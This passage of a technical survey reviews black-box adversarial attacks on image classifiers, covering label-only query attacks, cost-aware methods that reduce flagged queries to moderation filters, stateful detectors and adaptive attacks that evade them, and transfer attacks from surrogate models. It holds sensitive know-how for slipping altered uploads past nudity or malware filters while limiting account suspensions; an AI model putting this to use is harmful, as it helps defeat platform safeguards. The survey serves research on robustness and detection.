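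The fitted curve also shows how many queries the direction estimate needs. If the label changes abruptly at the boundary but each answer is wrong with probability ν, wrong answers cancel right ones and leave a fraction 1 − 2ν of the signal. The same accuracy then takes 1 / (1 − 2ν)² times as many queries. This factor is 1.23 at an error rate of 5%, 1.56 at 10%, and 100 at 45%, where the answers are nearly random.

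On handwritten digits, the median perturbations were these (Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of inputs):

| Wrong answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The majority vote took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse under noise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several randomised defences on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks.

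That conclusion is about the size of the perturbation, but the defences did raise the number of queries, which could reach a million at high noise levels. The measurement also slightly favours the attacker, because it records the distance to the point where the original label and a wrong one are equally likely. An image at that point fools the model at most half the time, so an attacker who needs reliable results must make a larger change.

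### Searching among plausible changes

Label-only attacks published in 2026 still use binary search and directions estimated from labels. Two of them change where the search takes place and how it starts.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that the attacker can train or download. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. The attack randomly changes these numbers, so every query alters the image in a way the decoder can produce, such as changing shapes or textures, rather than adding scattered pixel noise.

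Earlier attacks of this sort submitted the decoder's output itself. That output is slightly blurred even when the attacker has changed nothing, because compression loses detail. Khine and colleagues keep the original image x and add only the difference between two decoded images:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(E(x)),

where z is the altered list. If z equals E(x), the two decoded images cancel and x′ is exactly x. To return to the boundary, the attack does not follow a straight line but a semicircle with the original at one end and the current boundary point at the other. Every other point on that semicircle is closer to the original than the current point, at least as measured in the short list.

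They tested targeted attacks on 200 pairs of ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, a standard image network. The average Euclidean length of the perturbation was:

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Semicircle search on pixels | Latent chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.9 | 88.5 | 65.9 |
| 2,500 | 49.6 | 85.7 | 41.9 |
| 5,000 | 37.0 | 83.0 | 24.3 |
| 10,000 | 21.6 | 77.9 | 12.8 |

The paper's advertised sixfold improvement is relative to the semicircle search on pixels, the weakest attack in this comparison. Relative to HopSkipJump, the improvement is 1.7-fold after 10,000 queries, and HopSkipJump was slightly ahead after 1,000. The advantage also depends on the target. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, the pixel search reduced the average perturbation to 1.7 after 10,000 queries, while latent chords reduced it only to 3.1. This may be because the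 decoder cannot make the very fine adjustments needed to shorten a perturbation that is already small.

Khine and colleagues also report structural similarity, an index of visual likeness that is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.996 for untargeted attacks and 0.906 for targeted ones after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50. They report success rates of nearly 100% for targeted attacks, but with a similarity threshold of only 0.75. The same autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, also worked without retraining against classifiers of places and faces.

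Two parts of the paper need qualification. It says that adding a difference of decoded images doubles the dimensions available to the search from k, the length of the short list, to 2k, but the theorem shows only that there are at most 2k. For any one original image x, G(E(x)) is fixed, so the possible changes are a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and have at most k dimensions. The targeted attack also has a repair step for starting images that lose their label in the encoding. This step uses gradients of a classification loss, which a label-only attacker could get only from a different model.

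### Where a targeted attack starts

The other 2026 attack, *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), addresses the starting point of a targeted search. It builds on RayS, an earlier attack that considers only perturbations of the form r·d, where d is a list of +1s and −1s, one per input value, and r is a single size for all of them. This restriction makes sense under an L∞ limit, because strong white-box attacks often change every pixel by the full permitted amount. RayS begins with +1 everywhere. It flips the signs of the whole image, then of halves, quarters and ever smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that lets it reduce r.

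This works well when any wrong label will do. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, RayS succeeded on 93.4% of untargeted attempts within 5,000 queries at a limit of 0.03. It never succeeded in targeted attacks, even at a limit of 0.2, because it found no list d that led to the target label at any size. The restriction to equal changes causes this problem, because RayS has to find a sign pattern that produces the target label, while HopSkipJump can start from any photograph of the target class.

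GuidedRay takes the pattern from such a photograph. d is +1 wherever the reference photograph is brighter than the original and −1 wherever it is darker. This discards how much brighter or darker each value is, so the pattern often fails. On ImageNet, 10.1% of patterns taken from a photograph of the target class led to the target label at some size, compared with 0.5% of patterns taken from other photographs. The attack therefore makes many patterns by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the reference. It tests each pattern with one query, at a size that matches the overall distance between the two photographs. The first pattern that passes goes to the block-flipping search.

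Variety within a set of patterns matters more than the quality of any one pattern. On CIFAR-10, individual patterns worked about equally often whether they came from a set of near-duplicates (38%) or a varied set (40%). But a varied set contained at least one working pattern in 98% of trials, compared with 73% for a set of 200 near-duplicates.

Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections, including CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker had one reference photograph for each attempt.

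| Collection | Limit per value | GuidedRay, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries | Best other attack, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 30.4% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 40.2% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet limit is a fifth of the full brightness range, four times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2018. Their label-only attack succeeded much more often, 90% of the time, but needed a median of 2.7 million queries. In the newer results, which used a small query budget, most targeted attempts on ImageNet still failed.

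Most of these failures occur because the attack doesn't find a working starting pattern. In a separate test with up to 10,000 queries, Yuan and colleagues found one for only 42.0% of the ImageNet images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the full attack succeeded. Increasing the number of reference photographs to 30 raised success within 5,000 queries to 77.4%.

Adversarial training was a much bigger obstacle. On CIFAR-10 models trained with two versions of this defence, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries was 5.7%, compared with 81.0% on the undefended model. None of the other attacks tested exceeded 1.3% on the defended models.

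### A guarantee and its conditions

None of the attacks so far can promise a result. If HopSkipJump finds nothing within the limit, the model may be robust there or the search may have gone badly. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, present a method that, under stated assumptions, is certain to find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. It combines queries with a surrogate model:

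1. Draw 10,000 images from a separate collection, select the 299 closest to the image under attack, and ask the target model to label them.
2. Train a small surrogate on those labels, together with the image under attack.
3. Find an adversarial example for the surrogate with a white-box gradient attack, and submit it to the target model.
4. Stop if the target gives it the same wrong label. Otherwise, add the failed example to the training set with the target's answer, restrict the search to a smaller region around it, and return to step 2.

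The radius of the smaller region is a fixed fraction of the distance between the last two examples. If the fraction is one half and the first example changed the image by at most 0.03, the second example is at most 0.015 from the first, the third is at most 0.0075 from the second, and the eleventh is at most about 0.00003 from the tenth.

The proof assumes that, after each round of training, the surrogate gives the same label as the target on every image in the surrogate's training set, and that its score for that label exceeds the next-highest score by a fixed margin. This is plausible for a network with enough capacity and only a few hundred training images, and the attacker can check it. The method also assumes that the white-box attack on the surrogate finds an adversarial example in each shrunken region.

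These two conditions conflict when the region is small. Suppose the target keeps labeling the failed examples correctly. After retraining, the surrogate must also label the latest failure correctly, by at least the margin, yet mislabel some point very close to it. If there is a limit to how fast the surrogate's scores can change, it cannot do both below a certain radius. So as long as the white-box attack keeps succeeding on the surrogate, the target must mislabel an example before the region becomes that small.

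But nothing ensures that the white-box attack keeps succeeding. If a target model correctly labels every image within the size limit, it has no adversarial example there, so one of the guarantee's conditions must fail. The guarantee therefore cannot show in advance that a given model is vulnerable, and a run that finds nothing does not prove that the model is robust.

Chistyakova and Pautov propose the method partly as a tool for regulators and developers who need to show that a model falls short of a robustness standard. An adversarial example is enough to show this, whichever attack found it. The method also outperformed existing black-box attacks in their ImageNet experiments, which included vision transformers as targets, and that result doesn't depend on the theorem.

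## What each query costs the attacker

Counting queries gives each one equal weight. That is reasonable if a service charges a fixed fee per image, but misleading for a filter that screens uploads for nudity or malware, because the attacker can lose an account when an upload is rejected and loses almost nothing when one is accepted.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the target model puts it in a class the system is meant to block. Flagged queries may get the attacker throttled or suspended. The definition depends on the model's output, not the input's true class, so a puppy photograph that a nudity filter mistakes for nudity is flagged, while a successful adversarial example never is.

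### How many queries the filter flags

Debenedetti and colleagues counted flagged queries in untargeted label-only attacks on ImageNet. They treated each image's original label as the forbidden class because ImageNet contains little that anyone would filter. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a perturbation of Euclidean length 10 or, for RayS, a change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. OPT, a 2018 attack, measures the distance to the decision boundary in many random directions.

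| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

The filter would probably flag about half the queries from attacks that test random moves around the boundary. Score-based attacks would do worse because they typically start from the forbidden input itself, so the filter flags nearly every query until the attack succeeds.

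### Fewer flags, more queries

The attacker can avoid many flags by approaching the boundary from the accepted side. Suppose the attacker divides the line between an accepted image and the rejected original into 10,000 steps. A binary search finds the step where the answer changes in about 14 queries, and the filter flags about seven of them. Starting at the accepted image and moving one step at a time can take thousands of queries, but the filter flags only the last. A two-stage search moves 100 steps at a time until the first flag, then checks the last 100 steps one by one. It takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

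This change alone helps HopSkipJump little, because it uses 93% of its queries to test whether random moves keep the wrong label. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore replaced these tests with OPT's distance measurements. Each flagged query then completes a distance measurement, which gives the attacker more information than a single yes or no.

The modified attacks needed 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries than the originals. The largest reduction was for OPT, which was inefficient to begin with, and the modified OPT needed only 1.4 times fewer than the original HopSkipJump. The modified attacks also needed more unflagged queries, with RayS needing 2.1 to 3.4 times as many as its original version and the attacks that minimise Euclidean length needing 350 to 1,420 times as many.

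One version of RayS avoided this trade-off by using the two-stage search and stopping measurement once the new distance was clearly shorter than the old one. This cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and unflagged queries by 8%, so the original attack had been measuring more precisely than it needed to.

### When the exchange pays

Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio c, the cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one. Suppose attack A sends 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged queries, and attack B sends 200 flagged and 50,000 unflagged. In units of one unflagged query, their costs are

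A: 1,000c + 1,000

B: 200c + 50,000.

B sends 800 fewer flagged queries than A but 49,000 more unflagged ones, so it is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 61 times as much as an unflagged one (c > 49,000 / 800). If we count only total queries, A looks 25 times cheaper whatever the value of c.

On ImageNet, the modified RayS attack made about 103 flagged and 290 unflagged queries, compared with 244 and 84 for the original. The change lowers the attacker's total cost if c, the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one, exceeds roughly 1.4. Modifying HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged queries from 799 to about 1.1 million, so it lowers the total cost only if c exceeds roughly 3,300.

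Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the real ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, based on rules that Meta and X had published by 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations but allowed 1,000 photographs in one album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten. X's figures give a ratio of only 240 to 480 for one day, so the estimate assumes an account stays in use for several days. At these ratios, the modified RayS is clearly worthwhile, but the modified HopSkipJump may not be.

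They also tested RayS on a commercial nudity detector. The modified attack needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172 to reach a noticeable perturbation that left the content recognisable. On a platform that restricted accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

### Attacks for any cost ratio

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) criticizes these attacks for treating unflagged queries as free. Its example is an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account after every 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400 accounts.

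The framework takes the cost ratio c as an input and changes two parts of existing label-only attacks. The first is the boundary search, which now divides the interval in the ratio 1 to c instead of in half, with the shorter piece at the unflagged end. If c is 9, the attacker tests a point one tenth of the way from that end. The point has a 90% chance of being unflagged, which removes a tenth of the interval, and a 10% chance of being flagged, which removes nine tenths. At c = 1 this is a binary search, and as c grows it approaches the step-by-step search.

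At c = 9, shrinking an interval to a thousandth of its length costs about 50 units on average with a binary search and about 38 with the uneven search. Salmani and colleagues describe their split as minimising the expected cost, but it does so only approximately. Testing a point about 18% of the way along the interval would lower the cost to about 36.

The second change is to how the attack estimates a direction from random moves. Salmani and colleagues shift the centre of these moves away from the boundary, into the accepted region, so fewer are flagged, and give the rarer flagged answers more weight. If 90% of the moves are unflagged, each flagged answer counts nine times as much as an unflagged one, so the two groups have equal total weight. This keeps HopSkipJump's efficient yes-or-no tests, which Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced.

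They tested the changes on 500 ImageNet photographs. These are the median perturbations for HopSkipJump against one network, in Euclidean length:

| Cost ratio | Total budget | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The gains are small at low ratios, and one other adapted attack did slightly worse than its original at a ratio of 2. At ratios of 100 and 1,000, the new direction estimate alone shortened perturbations by about 40%. The adapted attacks also outperformed Debenedetti and colleagues' HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted. The method assumes the boundary is nearly flat close up and adds a setting the attacker may have to tune for each target.

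### Recognising an attack from its queries

A query attack that searches step by step sends thousands of almost identical images, because it tests many points close together to find a direction for each step. The attacker runs little risk of being noticed if the defender judges each query alone, but the queries are conspicuous if the defender compares them with one another. Stateful detection makes this comparison by keeping a record of past queries and looking for near-duplicates.

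Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first such detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A neural network converts each query into a list of 256 numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for images that look alike, including rotated or brightened copies. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account. If the average is below a threshold, the service closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images would raise a false alarm.

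Boundary Attack still succeeded every time in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. An attacker would have needed almost as many accounts as detections to produce one adversarial example. That is one detection every 51 queries, about the maximum rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can respond.

*Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* applies the same idea to text classifiers. Its detector caught more than 99.9% of attacks in the paper's tests.

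### Similar queries from honest users

Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a two-phase method intended to distinguish these from attacks.

1. The detector compares randomly chosen segments of each image with segments of earlier images and groups similar queries. Secret random numbers affect the comparison, which makes it harder to predict. The threshold is deliberately loose, so this phase also picks up many honest queries.
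2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the label of the first one and follows the model's score for that label through the group. A statistical test checks whether successive scores are correlated. In an attack they tend to be, because each query depends on earlier answers. Scores for camera frames should vary without such a pattern.

The defender can run the second phase even if the service shows users only labels.

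Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among ordinary photographs and camera frames. They used five attacks, with 20 starting images for each. For comparison, they used *Blacklight* (2020), an earlier detector that matches short fingerprints of image segments.

| Average over five attacks | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| New detector, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
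| New detector, ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| *Blacklight*, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| *Blacklight*, ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Tuning *Blacklight* removed its false alarms but lowered its detection rates to 0.67 and 0.54. The new detector recognised attacks within about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

The 6% false-alarm rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines the term in two ways. If it is the share of harmless queries that raise an alarm, 7,000 harmless images would produce 420 false alarms. If it is the share of alarms that are false, there would be about three false alarms for every 50 attack queries caught. In a separate test, the detector caught all 100 attack sequences on each image collection and raised no alarm on 300 harmless sequences. With only 300 sequences, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for a busy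 service.

### More accounts and adapted attacks

An attacker with many accounts can defeat a detector that keeps a separate record for each account. *Blacklight* therefore compares every query with those from all users and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. The shared record grows quickly, so the defender has to clear it periodically, perhaps daily, and a patient attacker could wait for each clearing.

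In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that an attacker who avoided detection by sending one batch of queries a day would need 333 days on average. An average attack takes 6,721 queries, and their detector needs about 20 to recognise it. But at the same rate, the modified RayS, which needed 311 queries against the commercial detector, would take only 15 days.

The more serious objection is that attackers can adapt to the detector. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) shows that attackers can learn something from rejections about how a detector measures similarity. Using this information raised attack success from almost zero to almost 100% against four detectors. Defenders cannot simply treat less similar queries as matches, because they would then reject more honest users. *Theoretically Principled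 Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of these detectors.

Li and colleagues respond by judging the whole sequence of queries. Their detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one. Attack queries form a dense tree, clustering around one point and then the next, while legitimate queries stay scattered. The adapted attacks succeeded in 4% of attempts against this detector, compared with 78% and 88% against two older ones. Its false-alarm rate on video frames was 0.23%, compared with 32% and 24% for the older detectors.

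In the main tests, where 1% of queries came from attacks, the detector caught 96% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. Attacks may be much rarer in practice. If one query in 10,000 came from an attack, a detector with the same rates would raise about four false alarms for every attack query it caught.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, detect attacks by how queries change instead of how similar they are. Suppose an attack adds fresh random noise u₁, u₂, u₃ to the same image. The changes between queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so nearly all of the dot product of the two changes comes from the u₂ they share, and the cosine of the angle between them is close to −0.5. The cosines for sequences of unrelated photographs don't cluster around one value. A classifier trained on these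 cosines from six attacks detected between 99.4% and 100% of query sequences when the same attacks were run against different networks.

Lee and colleagues tested adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the first phase of their detector. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of the 20 images tested from each dataset. Lee and colleagues did not test the adapted random-direction attack, which had beaten *Blacklight* on every ImageNet photograph in Li and colleagues' experiments.

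All these stateful detectors need several queries to recognise a pattern, so they cannot catch an attack that sends no trial queries. Li and colleagues' worst result was a 20% success rate for the adapted Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to images where the attack could succeed in fewer than ten queries.

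## Attacks built on a different model

An attacker can do without trial queries by finding an adversarial example on a surrogate model and submitting only the finished input to the target. The attack succeeds if the example transfers. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, define transfer for a single example. If x′ is an altered version of x that fools the surrogate f_S, it transfers to the target f_T when

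f_T(x′) ≠ f_T(x).

The transfer is targeted if f_T(x′) = f_S(x′) as well, so that both models make the same mistake.

A query attack uses the target's answers to guide its search, while a pure transfer attack gets no answer before the final submission. An attacker can also use queries to train a model to reproduce the target's answers, then use this copy as the surrogate, as in the 2016 attack on a remotely hosted network. Suya and colleagues note that such a copy only has to share the target's weaknesses, which should be easier than matching all its answers. Even so, one method for copying CIFAR-10 classifiers without any training data needs at least four million queries.

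The basic transfer attack has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate on public data for the same task, or download one.
2. Run a white-box attack on the surrogate, within the size limit.
3. Submit the result to the target.

According to Katzir and Elovici, about 30% to 70% of such examples fooled the target in earlier studies.

### Fitting the surrogate too closely

A stronger white-box attack can transfer worse to other models. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples. A single sign step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and a vision transformer on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but the transformer on only 7.5%, because the extra steps exploited details specific to ResNet-50. Most improvements to transfer attacks try to prevent this overfitting.

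One way is to steady the gradient. The momentum method keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

where μ sets how much of the old total remains and ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel is +2, −1, +2 and −1 in four successive steps. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down. With μ = 1 the running totals are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the pixel moves up every time. Later methods average the gradient over nearby images or search for a flat region, where the loss stays high even if the image shifts slightly. Another model's loss differs somewhat from the surrogate's, so a narrow peak on the surrogate may not be a peak on the target.

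Other attacks resize, shift or rotate the image, or mix it with other images, before computing each gradient. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. Varying the training images helps a classifier generalise for much the same reason.

A third group of attacks changes the loss to disrupt the features in a middle layer, rather than to lower the correct label's final score. The theory is that different networks have more in common in their middle layers than in their final ones. The better versions concentrate on the features that matter most to the correct label.

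The attacker can also improve the surrogate by retraining it or changing how gradients flow backwards through it. Another option is to attack several surrogates at once, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to exploit a weakness that the target shares. Some attackers instead train a generator, a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass.

### A common test for a hundred attacks

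Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255, and ten steps for untargeted attacks. The targets were convolutional networks, vision transformers and five defences. These are the untargeted success rates of two baselines and of the best attack in each group:

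| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-step | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Steadier gradients (MEF) | 99.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| Varied inputs (OPS) | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Internal features (BFA) | 98.4% | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| Retrained surrogate (DRA) | 94.3% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |
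| Four surrogates (MBA) | 99.8% | 53.7% | 82.1% | 48.6% |
| Generator (LTP) | 99.6% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% |

ViT and Swin are vision transformers. The last column overstates how well the attacks work because every wrong label counts as a success, including errors the model would have made on the unaltered image. Even the weakest attacks scored about 40% in that column.

The gains from momentum, varied inputs and flat regions are real, but many later refinements did not bring the improvements claimed for them. Variance tuning, a 2021 method that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7% over all models. Two later gradient methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang, Ge and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out strong earlier attacks.

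One of their own conclusions has the same problem. They say that adjusting each surrogate's weight works better than weighting all of them equally. In their test, equal weighting averaged 66.8%, while the four methods they cite averaged 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) that the usual size limit of 16 levels is too high, because a change that large may damage the picture enough to confuse any model. They retested seven attacks on 500 images that every model had labelled correctly. OPS, again the best, fooled three other networks on an average of 71.9% of images. With a limit of 4 levels, that average fell to 14.3%, though OPS still fooled the surrogate on 96.4%.

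A smaller limit makes any attack harder, so the drop alone does not prove that the earlier successes came from general damage. The plain multi-step attack averaged only 6.2% at 16 levels, which suggests that OPS did more than cause such damage. But the retest shows that success rates of 90% or more depend heavily on a limit that allows visible changes.

### Steps and minutes

A fixed number of steps is a poor basis for comparing attacks, because some require more computation per step than others. OPS, for example, computes gradients for many altered versions of the image at each step. Suya and colleagues argue that an attacker cares about the success rate reached in the available time. They ran 11 targeted attacks from the same four surrogates, first for 100 steps and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

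SMI-FGSM, an attack that combines gradients from different regions of the image, did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with varied inputs, when both ran for the same number of steps. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same amount of time. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, in less time than another attack, Admix-FGSM, needed for the usual 40 steps.

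The ranking of query attacks can also depend on whether they are compared by number of queries or by computing time. A label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each query beat RayS at small query budgets, but RayS achieved more in the same computing time. Running times depend on the hardware and the code, so they are harder to reproduce than step counts. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation they use, but their benchmark still fixes the number of steps.

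### Why examples transfer

An early explanation of transfer was that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries, so a perturbation that crosses one boundary often crosses the other. If so, transfer should work equally well in both directions between two models, and the models should usually make the same mistake. Earlier experiments contradicted both predictions. Katzir and Elovici reply that only the boundaries around the particular image matter. This is true by the definition of transfer and doesn't help predict which examples will transfer.

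A related explanation is that transfer depends on how many independent directions lead from an image to an error. The more of these directions each model has, the more likely the two models are to share some, and the more adversarial examples should transfer between them. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* cites an estimate of 25 such directions for handwritten digits.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer to the data. Images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Models trained on separate samples of similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them fools both. If so, transfer should depend more on what the models have learned than on their architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found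 a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining, which is consistent with this explanation. However, a shared backbone network mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) analyses transfer using three measurable properties: how closely the two models' gradients align, how large the target's gradients are, and how much the surrogate varies with its training data. Because the surrogate and the target have different roles, these properties can explain why attacks transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. The paper also predicts that simpler, strongly regularised surrogates will work better.

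When there are many inputs, a slight alignment between two models' gradients can be enough for an attack to transfer. Attacks can therefore transfer between image networks even though *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found their gradients to be almost perpendicular. In the earlier linear model, getting the sign right for 52% of the inputs was enough to raise the score, which corresponds to a cosine of only 0.04.

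*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds the condition that the attacker must change the input. Two networks can compute the same function but store their intermediate results differently, one as (a, b) and the other as (b, a). Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number changes a in one network and b in the other, so an attack made directly on the stored numbers may not transfer. The feature-based attacks above avoid this problem because they still alter pixels.

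Evidence is mixed on whether adversarially trained surrogates improve transfer attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that these surrogates produce more transferable examples, and attributed this to the surrogates' use of meaningful image regions that other models also rely on. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that extremely robust surrogates made attacks on ordinary targets less effective. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* found no clear relation between a defended surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transfer.

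The size limit may explain part of the disagreement. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the plain multi-step attack built on an adversarially trained Swin network fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images with a limit of 16 levels, a higher rate than OPS built on an ordinary ResNet-50. With a limit of 4 levels, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time, despite their shared architecture.

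### One chosen label on an unseen model

An untargeted example succeeds if it falls anywhere outside the region where the target model gives the correct label. A targeted example must fall inside the region for one particular label, and that region may have a different shape and position on the target than on the surrogate. For example, both models may misclassify an altered photograph of a cat but assign it different wrong labels.

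In practice, targeted attacks succeed much less often than untargeted ones. OPS fooled the vision transformer on 90.6% of images in the untargeted benchmark but produced the chosen label on only 13.0%, even though the targeted attack ran for 300 steps instead of ten. The best targeted result came from L2T, which learns which combination of image changes to apply at each step. It reached 41.5% on the same transformer and 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, so its lead contradicts the review's claim that specially designed targeted methods generally do better. In the retest at 4 levels, OPS produced the chosen label on other networks 0.3% of the time.

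### Choosing an example without feedback

An attacker cannot tell from an average success rate whether a particular example will work. Katzir and Elovici describe someone trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system undetected, who would need better than an 80% chance of success. They tested whether such an attacker could predict better than by guessing whether an example would work, even when the attacker knew the target's architecture, training data and training method.

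Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used one as the surrogate for the other 100. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, and 23% of them gave it the same wrong label as the surrogate. They then made matching examples on a second surrogate that again differed only in its starting weights. The two surrogates' examples had the same outcome in 80% of untargeted cases, but mostly because both failed. After they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted transfer and 14% for targeted transfer.

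They conclude that predicting the success of a single example is practically impossible, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Their examples lay very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, whereas attackers usually push theirs further past it. Success also depended on the original image. On handwritten digits, success rates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among examples made from the same image, compared with 18 across all examples. An attacker who can choose the image could therefore improve the odds by testing on their own networks, but only if the target resembles those networks. The same examples' success rates against neural networks and against random forests, which combine many decision trees, had a correlation of only 0.24.

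The attacker also can't tell from the surrogate when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates on nearly every image almost immediately, while success on the target kept rising for many more steps. On an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept increasing. When a transfer attack fails, defenders can't conclude that their model is robust, because the attacker may have chosen an unsuitable surrogate.

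### Adding a few queries

An attacker can check whether an example works with a single query to the target. Hybrid attacks combine surrogates with queries. Some use the surrogate to find a starting point or promising directions for a query search, while others use the target's answers to retrain the surrogates or adjust their weights.

Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid to test published claims. They made examples on four surrogates, submitted them, and ran Square Attack only on the images where transfer failed. The hybrid succeeded on every image, with an average of 117 queries. Square Attack alone needed 2,317, and ODS-RGF, a published hybrid with the same surrogates, needed 1,242 and succeeded on 97.7% of images. An average of 117 is about what one would expect if 95% of examples worked at the first attempt and the rest took the usual 2,317 queries. The average therefore combines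 images that needed almost no queries with a few that still required a long, detectable search.

### Training settings that help against one attack

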